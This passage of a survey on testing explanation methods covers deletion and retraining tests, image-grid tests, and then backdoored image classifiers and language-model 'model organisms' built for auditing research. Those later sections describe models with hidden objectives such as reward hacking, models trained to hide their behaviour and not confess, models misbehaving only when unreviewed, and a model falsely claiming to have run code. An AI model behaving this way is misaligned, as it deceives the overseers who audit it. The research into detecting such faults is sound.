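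Removing the words an explanation marks as important should greatly reduce the model's confidence in its prediction (high comprehensiveness), while keeping only those words should reduce it little (low sufficiency). For images, testers often remove more and more pixels, plot the model's output, and measure the area under the curve. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses such curves, but alters the pixels in two different ways because earlier work found that the scores were sensitive to the method of alteration.

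All these tests rely on the assumption that the output drops because information was removed. But the tester has to replace the removed pixels with something, such as black, and the network may respond to the replacement.

An invented example shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose a network has only two classes, flatworm and crossword puzzle. The flatworm score $a$ is 3 if the worm is visible and 0 otherwise. The crossword score $b$ is 5 if the picture contains a black square and 0 otherwise. The network's confidence in flatworm is $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$. The photograph has four parts, one with the worm and three with plain sand.

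| Part blacked out | Flatworm score | Crossword score | Confidence in "flatworm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0.953 |
| The worm | 0 | 5 | 0.007 |
| A patch of sand | 3 | 5 | 0.119 |

The drop is 0.946 for a heat map that correctly marks the worm and 0.834 for one that marks a patch of sand. The second heat map looks nearly as good, although the sand had no influence on the original prediction. If the network didn't react to black squares, the drops would be 0.453 and 0, respectively.

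The example is modelled on a real case. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph. ResNet-50 classified the result as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether they had covered the most important parts, the least important parts or a random selection. When they covered a random half of each picture across ImageNet, the predictions were similarly concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

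Jain and colleagues then ran a deletion test on ResNet-50 using four sets of LIME explanations: its own, those of a ResNet-50 with a different seed, those of a different kind of network, and random ones. All four changed the network's predictions at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish real explanations from random ones. LIME also covers patches, so it has the same problem. When they ran LIME with eight different covering colours, the explanations for ResNet-50 agreed with each other hardly more than random explanations would.

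Vision transformers offer a way around this, because the tester can remove some patches without replacing them. In this version of the test, the transformer's predictions changed fastest when its own explanations were used to choose which patches to remove. Explanations from a transformer with a different seed came second, and the rest had little effect.

Words are easier to remove by comparison, as Jain and colleagues note, but a sentence with missing words is also unusual, and this can affect a language model's predictions. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed the same random words from texts in five ways. For one model and dataset, cutting the words out reduced accuracy by up to 4.72 percentage points more than setting the model's attention to them to zero.

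### Retraining on damaged pictures

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are removed comes simply from the images being unlike the training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures evidently still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

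Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Draw heat maps of all training and test pictures with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixels in every picture with the average colour, at several levels from 10% to 90%.
3. Train new networks from random weights on the altered training pictures, five for each level.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower it is, the better the explanation method did at finding the informative pixels.

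On three large image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random, and often worse. SmoothGrad was no better either. Only SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad were much better than random.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data. Each example $\mathbf{x}$ has 16 features, and its label depends on whether a hidden number $z$ is positive:

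$$\mathbf{x}=0.1\,z\,\mathbf{a}+\eta\,\mathbf{d}+0.1\,\epsilon$$

The vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed, while $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random noise. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features carry information about $z$. The researchers then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The accuracy of a linear model fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they removed informative features. They take this as evidence that a deletion test without retraining is wrong and ROAR is right.

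The formula allows a different reading, because the noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features and is much larger than the signal. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four. If the original model did this, it relied on the uninformative features, and its accuracy fell because it could no longer subtract the noise correctly. The retrained model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. Deletion without retraining would then show which features the original model depends on, while ROAR would show which features any model would need.

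Zhou and colleagues make essentially this objection to tests that delete the features an explanation marks and then retrain the model. Suppose a model uses only feature $x_1$, but a model using only $x_2$ would be just as accurate. A correct explanation marks $x_1$. When the experimenter deletes $x_1$, the retrained model switches to $x_2$, and the correct explanation fails the test because accuracy stays the same.

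Suppose a network recognises arthritis by the hospital's tag. An engineer looking for bugs needs a heat map that marks the tag. But when ROAR removes the tags and trains a new network, that network may learn to use the knee itself. If its accuracy is similar, ROAR gives the heat map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network is not the one that the explanations came from. They also expect accuracy to fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone. That fall would reveal the redundancy, but not which of the redundant features the original network used.

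### The shape of the hole

Retraining also causes a problem when a heat map follows the outline of a bird, because the new network can recognise the bird by the shape of the hole left by the removed pixels. ROAD, a later method, addresses this by filling holes with estimated values, and it doesn't retrain. ROAR could also rank the same methods differently depending on whether the tester removed the most or the least relevant pixels first, which the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) gives as another reason for the change.

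The filling does not remove every effect of shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; updated for a 2026 workshop) compared two ways of removing pixels at random from bird photographs. With 90% of pixels removed, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 5% when they formed one rectangular block. Neither choice of pixels depended on a model, yet ROAR would rate the block as a far better explanation.

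They then blurred the heat maps of real explanation methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across methods, the smoothness of the maps was closely related to the ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects while other methods remove scattered pixels, so part of the advantage of these two methods may come from the shape of the regions they remove.

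Song and colleagues also prove that a map with no information about the model can score better than an informative one. Roughly, suppose the label always equals feature 1 and feature 2 is noise. An explanation that identifies whichever feature the model uses will sometimes pick feature 2, and deleting feature 2 doesn't hurt a retrained model's performance. An explanation that always picks feature 1 scores better, regardless of the model. For debugging, this score favors the wrong explanation, since the user needs to know when a model relies on noise.

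Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, change the training less. They fine-tune a network once, blacking out one random patch in half of the pictures. Because the patch's position is random, it gives no information about the class. They can then test any number of explanation methods on this network. For each test picture, they black out one patch at a time, record how much the class score falls, and check whether the heat map ranks the patches in the same order.

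Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy with the most damaging patches covered from 41.94% to 53.97% and hardly changed its accuracy on intact pictures, so the loss from covering a patch shrank from 34 to 23 percentage points. Much of the difference was probably because the black patch was unfamiliar before fine-tuning, although the network may also have learned to depend less on any single part of the picture. Hesse and colleagues remove only one patch at a time, so their test can still miss a tag that appears twice.

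### What a trained model does with missing words

The usual argument for retraining, made by Hooker and colleagues, is that without it nobody can tell whether accuracy falls because information is missing or because the input is unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues reply that the cause is unambiguous for one trained model, since the tester replaced some words and that changed the model's output. Training on such inputs would have produced a different model, which might have answered differently.

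Hase and colleagues have another objection to strange inputs, based on what people expect from an explanation. A person who hears that a word was important assumes the model learned from its training data to treat that word as evidence. This assumption is partly false when the explanation relies on strange inputs. Suppose researchers train BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, and explain a prediction by replacing the word with a mask symbol. Every explanation depends on the model's output for the mask symbol, which never occurred in this training, so that output depends largely on the random starting weights and other settings. They call such explanations socially misaligned, meaning they convey something other than what people take them to convey.

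Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training text, with the same label but 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. Unlike ROAR, it uses the same model for the explanation and the test, so Zhou and colleagues' objection about switching features doesn't apply. An engineer could explain and deploy a model trained this way, but the method doesn't help with a model she can't retrain.

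The training changed the test scores considerably. Hase and colleagues tested a simple method that tries random selections of words and keeps the best-scoring one. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, its comprehensiveness fell from 55.78 to 31.62. They suggest that strange inputs make high scores easy to find, because some selections happen to push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Random selection also beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, so a good sufficiency score is weak evidence of a good explanation. But some of the fall in comprehensiveness must have a different cause, because a model trained to work with half the words missing will depend less on any one word.

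*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that explanation methods for language models spread their scores differently, so a deletion test may remove much more information for one method than for another. It corrects for the amount of information the test is expected to remove. This makes the comparison fairer, but the model still receives texts with parts missing.

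### Finding the right tile

Image-grid tests avoid deletion. The tester tiles several pictures of different classes into one large image, asks for the heat map of one class, and checks whether the map marks the right tile. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used grids of two by two, made of ImageNet pictures that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the correct tile:

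$$L=\frac{P_{\text{correct}}}{P_1+P_2+P_3+P_4}$$

$P_k$ is the sum of the positive attribution in tile $k$, and $P_{\text{correct}}$ is the sum for the correct tile. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version, uses three-by-three grids, which lower that score to 0.11 and are generally harder.

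Gradient-based methods did badly when they scored image pixels, with positive attribution almost as likely outside the tile as inside. Grad-CAM did well, but it normally explains only the last part of a network. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the same late layer, it did about as well. Blurring Integrated Gradients' pixel maps also helped a lot in both networks they used, which also suggests that these tests strongly reward smooth maps.

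A tiled image is easier for an explanation method than a natural scene. Each tile has a clear object, a straight border and a quarter of the area, so a very coarse map is enough. More importantly, the evidence for each class is in a separate tile. On a knee X-ray, the tag and the worn joint both count towards the same diagnosis, and the user wants to know how much the network relies on each. The grid test doesn't measure whether a method can divide the credit between two cues for one class.

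Even so, the right tile is not a guaranteed ground truth. When a grid contained two breeds of dog, the second dog influenced the score for the first, so a map that marked both was arguably correct. Rao and colleagues therefore built a version in which each tile has its own classifier, disconnected from the other tiles. Any attribution to another tile is then certainly wrong. Grad-CAM failed when two tiles showed the same class, because it marked both. Gradient-based methods were almost perfect, but only because the gradient of a disconnected tile is exactly zero. The test can prove that a method marks something irrelevant, but it cannot show whether the method marks the right things within a tile.

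### Strange inputs and ordinary faults

For a fault on ordinary inputs, a deletion result is suggestive but needs a control. If the engineer covers the hospital's tag with a black patch and the prediction changes, the cause could be the missing tag or the patch itself. Covering areas of the same size elsewhere helps to distinguish the two. Replacing the tag with something that belongs there, such as the usual dark background of an X-ray, is also better than covering it. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) combines both ideas for video by regenerating the input without the content in question and comparing the effect with that of deleting an equal number of randomly chosen elements.

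One could reply that many users want to know how a model behaves on strange inputs, because cameras get dirty and scanners break. Hase and colleagues' point about a single trained model supports this reply, since the model's response to a damaged input is a fact about that model. The flatworm experiment even showed that ResNet-50 mistakes black squares for crossword puzzles, a fault that nobody had planted. But the list of wrong predictions revealed this fault, and a deletion score would have hidden it by crediting the drop in confidence to the heat map.

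Tests on the unusual inputs they expect to meet also serve users with this concern better than tests with black squares. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) compares heat maps for a pedestrian detector between two domains of images. It scores each map by the area under a deletion curve, with a smaller area counting as a better explanation. The curve for a weak detection starts low, so its area can be small whatever the heat map marks, and maps could seem to improve in a domain where the detector is doing worse. The study therefore groups detections by initial confidence and treats a difference between domains as evidence about the explanations only if it persists within these groups.

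## Backdoors and hidden behaviours that have to be discovered

Deletion tests and most tests with planted artifacts start from an input that contains whatever the explanation should find. Backdoors allow a harder test. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, so experimenters can withhold every image with the trigger and check whether an explanation method reveals what the trigger is. Casper and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in 2023, and other researchers have since run similar tests on language models with a hidden habit or goal.

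### Twelve backdoors in one network

Casper and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on slightly altered data. This gave it 12 backdoors of three types:

- A patch backdoor responds to a small picture pasted anywhere in the image. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network predict "bullfrog". The researchers pasted each patch into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. They blurred the patch's border so that the network couldn't simply learn to look for sharp edges.
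- A style backdoor responds to the texture of the whole image. If a program redraws a photograph in the style of elephant skin, the network predicts "ice cream". These also took one in 3,000 images.
- A natural-feature backdoor responds to an object that is really in the photograph, such as a fork, which makes the network predict "cicada". The researchers changed no pixels here. They only relabelled about one in 1,500 images, all of which happened to contain the object.

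Half of the patch and style backdoors work on any image, while the rest work only on images of a particular class. For instance, the jellybean style makes the model label a piggy bank as a "ruler" but should have no effect on other classes. These class-specific backdoors imitate faults that come from an unusual combination of features.

The patches changed the prediction as intended in 92% to 98% of validation images, the styles in 82% to 100%, and the natural features in 31% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. A developer might notice this drop but could not tell from it that forks or elephant skin were triggers.

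### Heat maps against an edge detector

A heat map can only mark what is in the image, so Casper and colleagues used images that contained the patches. They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 of these images, using the ResNet-50 and a second network with the same backdoors, and measured how well each map correlated with a mask of the patch. They did the same with an edge detector for comparison.

Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, and three other methods that alter parts of the input beat it modestly on average, and the remaining ten methods did not. It makes sense that altering the input worked better, because covering the trigger switches the backdoor off. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones,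 and sets of features, so its success may be partly due to the size of the patches.

The score is harsh on maps that mark only part of the patch. Suppose that the patch covers a fraction $p$ of the image, and that a map marks a smaller fraction $q$, all of it inside the patch. The correlation is then

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}}$$

A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8% of a 224-by-224 image. A map that marks 5% of the patch and nothing else scores 0.21, although it would show a person where the trigger is. A map that marks the whole patch and an equally large area elsewhere scores 0.67. But an edge detector also draws thin lines and leaves most of the patch unmarked, so the choice of score probably doesn't explain why so many methods failed to beat it.

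Attribution methods did much better in Denain and Steinhardt's test than in Casper and colleagues'. Denain and Steinhardt compared each heat map with the maps of normal networks, and this identified images with triggers almost perfectly. Casper and colleagues tested the situation of a user who has only one network and one heat map.

### Drawing the trigger from scratch

Feature synthesis doesn't need an image containing the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own. For each backdoor, they gave each method the target class and kept the ten best of the 100 pictures it generated.

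They then surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine. For each backdoor, the participants chose which of eight options the pictures reminded them of. One option was the real trigger, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the methods, where each figure for a type is the average over its four backdoors:

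| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| The same, with a retrained image generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Feature visualisation of the class (better of two versions) | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Pictures from all nine methods | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

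The best single method uses an image generator, a network that draws realistic pictures. It adjusts the generator's internal state until the resulting patch makes the classifier predict the target class wherever someone pastes it. SNAFUE, one of the new methods, looks for real photographs that the classifier represents similarly to these patches. TABOR comes from security research, where it had worked on triggers of a few pixels.

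No method did well on styles, and success on the other types was inconsistent. With the original version of the generator method, 98% of participants recognised the fork, but only 1% did with the retrained generator. For the strawberry patch, 69% succeeded with the retrained generator and 10% with the original. Participants did best on average when they saw the pictures from all nine methods, though the difference from the best single method was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods rather than searching for one that always works.

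Many scores are far below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, and some are zero, so uninformative pictures must have reminded many people of the same wrong option. Such associations could also inflate scores. TABOR reached 45% for the jellybean style, but a patch of colourful noise may remind people of jellybeans whatever the network has learned. A survey with pictures made from a network without backdoors would have shown how often this happens.

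The test is also easier than discovery in practice, because the target class is already known and the correct answer is among the options. A developer with no particular suspicion would have to look at ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes, and most of those pictures would show ordinary features of their class.

### Four secret triggers

A competition on the same benchmark gave entrants no list of options to choose from. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the network also contained four natural-feature backdoors whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Entrants knew the target classes, such as "lawn mower" and "coho salmon", and could use any means to work out the triggers. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

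All five entries found the spoon trigger, and two found all four triggers. SNAFUE found only the spoon. These results are better evidence of discovery than the survey because the entrants had to name the object themselves. They also show that a fairly weak backdoor can be found, since the chair trigger changed the prediction in only 17.6% of cases.

Both of the fully successful entries compared the network with a normal one. TextCAVs, by Nicolson, is a version of TCAV that replaces the example pictures with a word. It translates the word's representation in CLIP, a model that relates text to images, into the classifier's activations. A language model generated words related to the ImageNet classes, and the method ranked them by how much more sensitive the backdoored network was to each word than a normal ImageNet network was. This largely removes the need for a TCAV user to think of the concept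 first. The other entry, by Yun and colleagues, retrained an image generator and used differences between the two networks' predictions to select its patches. Developers can make this comparison if they start from a public model they trust, but not if the original training caused the fault.

Yun and colleagues' method also beat the previous best of 49% in the multiple-choice survey. The style backdoors remained undiscovered. The organisers suggest that current techniques may be unable to show a style, or that these particular styles are too hard for people to recognise.

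### How far a backdoor resembles an unknown fault

Casper and colleagues argue that looking for a trigger is much like looking for a real fault that a test set has missed. In both cases the network fails on a feature that the user's data don't contain, so good results on those data don't rule out the failure. They consider natural-feature backdoors the most realistic. A backdoored network learns to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada in the same way that an ordinary ImageNet network learns to associate forks with food.

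However, they concede that a planted backdoor tends to create an unusually strong association, so finding the backdoor may be much easier than debugging a real model. A style that works in 100% of images is unlike most faults that come from ordinary data collection.

However, the strength of a trigger doesn't seem to have decided whether methods revealed it in the benchmark. The natural features were by far the weakest triggers, yet the best methods revealed them most often, while people almost never recognised the styles. The comparison isn't clean, because the natural features appeared in twice as many training images, they all worked on any image, and participants chose between words for them but between pictures for the other types. Still, a fork is easier to draw on a patch than a texture is, so a method's success probably depends as much on the form of the fault as on its strength.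 A real fault could be strong but take a form that these methods can't draw.

The benchmark paper cautions against drawing strong conclusions from either success or failure. It says that failure on the benchmark is probably not strong evidence against a method, and the competition report calls such tests a basic sanity check, since many real faults are probably not like backdoors.

### Language models with an implanted behaviour

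A language model can have a fault that no single word or object triggers, such as a tendency to flatter people or to favour one country in discussions of foreign policy. Researchers deliberately train models to have such faults and call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in place of humans. An auditor then has to find out what the fault is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether human auditors could find a model's hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this objective as reward hacking, meaning that the model aimed for a high score in training and not for what the score was supposed to measure. The model had also learned to conceal the objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

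*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the objective, getting high scores from the reward model, by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active. The teams also used other techniques, and with four teams and one model it is hard to say how much any technique contributed. The experiment is also difficult to extend, because people who know the answer can't take part again.

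AuditBench replaces the people with a language-model agent that can repeat an audit any number of times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to exhibit one of 14 behaviours. One version withholds information from users who might harm animals, for example, and another invents citations about AI safety. They used two methods to implant each behaviour:

- In transcript distillation, the model learns from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
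- In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learns from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a model with its name showed the behaviour.

The resulting models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore collected prompts that led to confessions and trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning only trained them on examples of evasive answers, while a method called KTO also penalised confessions and worked better. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 models.

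### What helped the auditing agent

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten predictions, and the audit counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them captured the behaviour. This is a generous rule, because an audit could succeed with nine wrong predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

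With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools only used text:

- Text completion, at 58.0%, gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual division into user and assistant.
- User sampling, at 53.2%, asks the model to write the user's next message.
- Prefilling, at 51.6%, writes the beginning of the model's answer for it.

These figures are for versions in which a second language model generates many varied inputs and returns all the results. When the agent had to generate the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat, scoring 34.5% to 35.0%.

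User sampling was especially good at revealing a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company. When asked to write as a user, the model wrote as people who claimed to work there, which led the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. The agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the model trained on transcripts, but rarely found it with chat alone.

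Tools that use a model's activations helped less. These included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, the five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on the corresponding models trained on transcripts. When KTO had suppressed the confessions, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them.

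One case shows why comparison with simpler tools matters. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features related to regulation and criticism of governments. With prefilling or text completion, it found the bias in 15 of 16 audits each. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, likewise found that a language model's descriptions of how two models differ were competitive with those from sparse autoencoders, and were usually more abstract.

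Part of the trouble was how the agent used its tools, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the audits that offered simple text completion, the agent never tried it. In another case, the model wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A person, or a more capable agent, might have connected those features to the model's fault.

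Tools also caused false alarms. Honesty steering is supposed to make a model's answers more honest by adding a vector to its activations. The steered models' answers often described faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

How the researchers trained the model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with the weaker suppression of confessions, and in 22.2% of audits of models trained on transcripts with KTO. In the second group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool tested only on the first group would have looked much more effective.

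### Traces of the training data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* offers a reason for suspecting that many of these models are too easy to read. Its method for comparing a fine-tuned model with the original requires no text related to the implanted behaviour:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. Record the activations $h$ in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words).
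3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the passages. For position $j$ and $N$ passages $x$, this gives

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\bigl(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\bigr)$$

4. Translate the vector $\bar\delta_j$ into words. A technique called Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which words the model then considers most likely.
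5. Add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

One of the models had learned false facts about baking from invented documents. The average difference reflected this even on random web text, where the most likely words included "culinary". When the researchers added the vector, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about a cake-baking method. These results suggest that training changed more than the model's information about cakes.

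They repeated this with 33 fine-tuned models of between 1 and 32 billion parameters and gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The agent identified at least the general subject or nature of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no activation differences. It gave a detailed and largely correct description in 30% of cases with the activation differences and 1% without them. The activation differences are therefore better at revealing what the training data were about than what is wrong with the model.

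The researchers suspect overfitting. Every training document is about cakes, so the model can reduce its errors by being ready to talk about cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the effect of the vector from the fine-tuned model's activations and measured how well it then predicted text. Let $P$ be the projection onto the direction of $\bar\delta$ and $I$ the identity matrix. The altered activation is

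$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}$$

which takes the original model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else as it was. All three models in this test became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting general text, as one would expect if the change had been a form of overfitting. For the third, the effect on general text was no larger than that of comparable directions chosen at random.

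Ordinary training doesn't seem to leave such marks, since the researchers found little or nothing when they applied the method to models that had learned to chat from broad data. A tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore be responding to a constant signal that a fault from broad training would lack. In AuditBench, tools that use activations helped mainly with models trained on documents, which is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it, because those models were also easier to audit by text alone. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite it as a reason for varying how they trained their models.

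### Diluting the training data

The proposed remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data, which makes a constant focus on cakes less useful during training. The researchers kept the 40,000 documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of web text. Even the smallest amount clearly weakened the traces. When there were as many web passages as documents, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject in any of the models. The added text also left the false facts less firmly implanted, most noticeably in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers recommend mixing in as much other text as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

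Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm that mixing unrelated data into the training reliably makes a planted habit harder to detect. They trained small models to have one of three harmless habits: holding false beliefs about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They implanted each habit in several ways and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit harder to detect in two and easier in two, and made no real difference in four.

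The adjustment may account for some of the disagreement. If mixing also weakens the implanted belief, a model can become harder to read because there is less to find, and Szablewski and colleagues designed their study to remove this effect. The adjustment probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because two of the three models in the earlier study lost most of their traces with a much smaller loss of belief. The two studies also used different training methods and different ways of reading the activations.

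### More realistic ways to implant a behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues tried two other ways to make the models more realistic. All the training data for OLMo 2, a small language model, is public, so the researchers were able to repeat one of its original training stages with some of the data changed to agree with the habit, instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. In this stage, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting models were nearly always among the two hardest to read with activation oracles and with steering.

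The second way is distillation, in which a model of a different design is trained on the answers of a model that already has the habit. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of cases for these students, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The rate was lowest for students of DPO-trained models, at 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that invented training data have an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the model, whereas a student learns the habit only from text in its teacher's normal style.

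These differences remained even though the models showed their habits equally often, and the ranking of training methods differed between habits. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake models, so chance in training is unlikely to be the cause. The models had only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is much less serious than deception, so larger models with more serious faults could give different results. Still, the study makes it hard to draw conclusions about a tool from models trained in only one way.

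Unrealistic training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that developers of these models usually check only whether the behaviour is present. Some published models had lost much of their general ability. One set had learned to follow a secret rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car, but had been trained only on "yes" and "no" answers. When an auditor asked one of these models to explain its decision, it gave no reasons.

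Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with DPO, which preserved more of their abilities, and tested them again with the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a model directly into words. The logit lens became most useful in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Similarly, in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens tended to work better in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, so something else about the training may be responsible.

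They recommend that developers compare a model organism with the original in three respects: how reliably it shows the behaviour, how much ability it has kept, and whether its written reasoning and activations still look natural. Their own training method starts with DPO and then averages the new weights with the old ones:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

With $q=1$ the behaviour is at full strength, and with $q=0$ it is gone. They applied this to models with implanted medical biases, which an agent then audited without knowing the bias. One model recommended overly aggressive treatment for young patients. Its bias was as frequent at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$, and became too rare only at $q=0.6$ or below. Its medical accuracy and reasoning style moved back towards those of the original model.

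Wang and colleagues also advise against mixing ordinary conversations into the training data unless there is a specific need. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, because the models picked up the style of the added data, such as bulleted lists. Even without mixing, their models had almost no readable traces in the activations. Narrow training therefore doesn't always leave such traces, and a developer can check for them before trying to remove them.

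### Confirming a suspicion

A different approach to auditing uses further training as the test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model should relearn a behaviour it already has more easily than it learns a new one. They train it on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a small random share $p$ of the trainable parameters. If $e_p$ is how strongly the model then shows the behaviour, and $e_1$ the result of updating all of them, the score is

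$$R=\frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

A high score at a small $p$ suggests that the model already had the behaviour. The share of parameters must be neither too small nor too large, because no model learns anything with too few parameters and every model does with too many.

Kane and colleagues first tested this on five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The other model never misbehaved. None of the ten prompting techniques distinguished the two models in any pair. After training with 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly in all five pairs, although the training examples didn't mention reviews. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, using examples that were only related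 to the hidden behaviour. The researchers had selected these seven because they showed their behaviour clearly before the test.

They also tried the method on a behaviour that nobody had implanted. An earlier search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to falsely claim that it had run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the score was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two.

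An auditor can use this method to confirm a suspected behaviour without knowing its trigger, which is often the hardest part to guess. But she has to write examples of the behaviour first, so the method can't find behaviours she doesn't already suspect. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

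## What people do with explanations when they look for a fault

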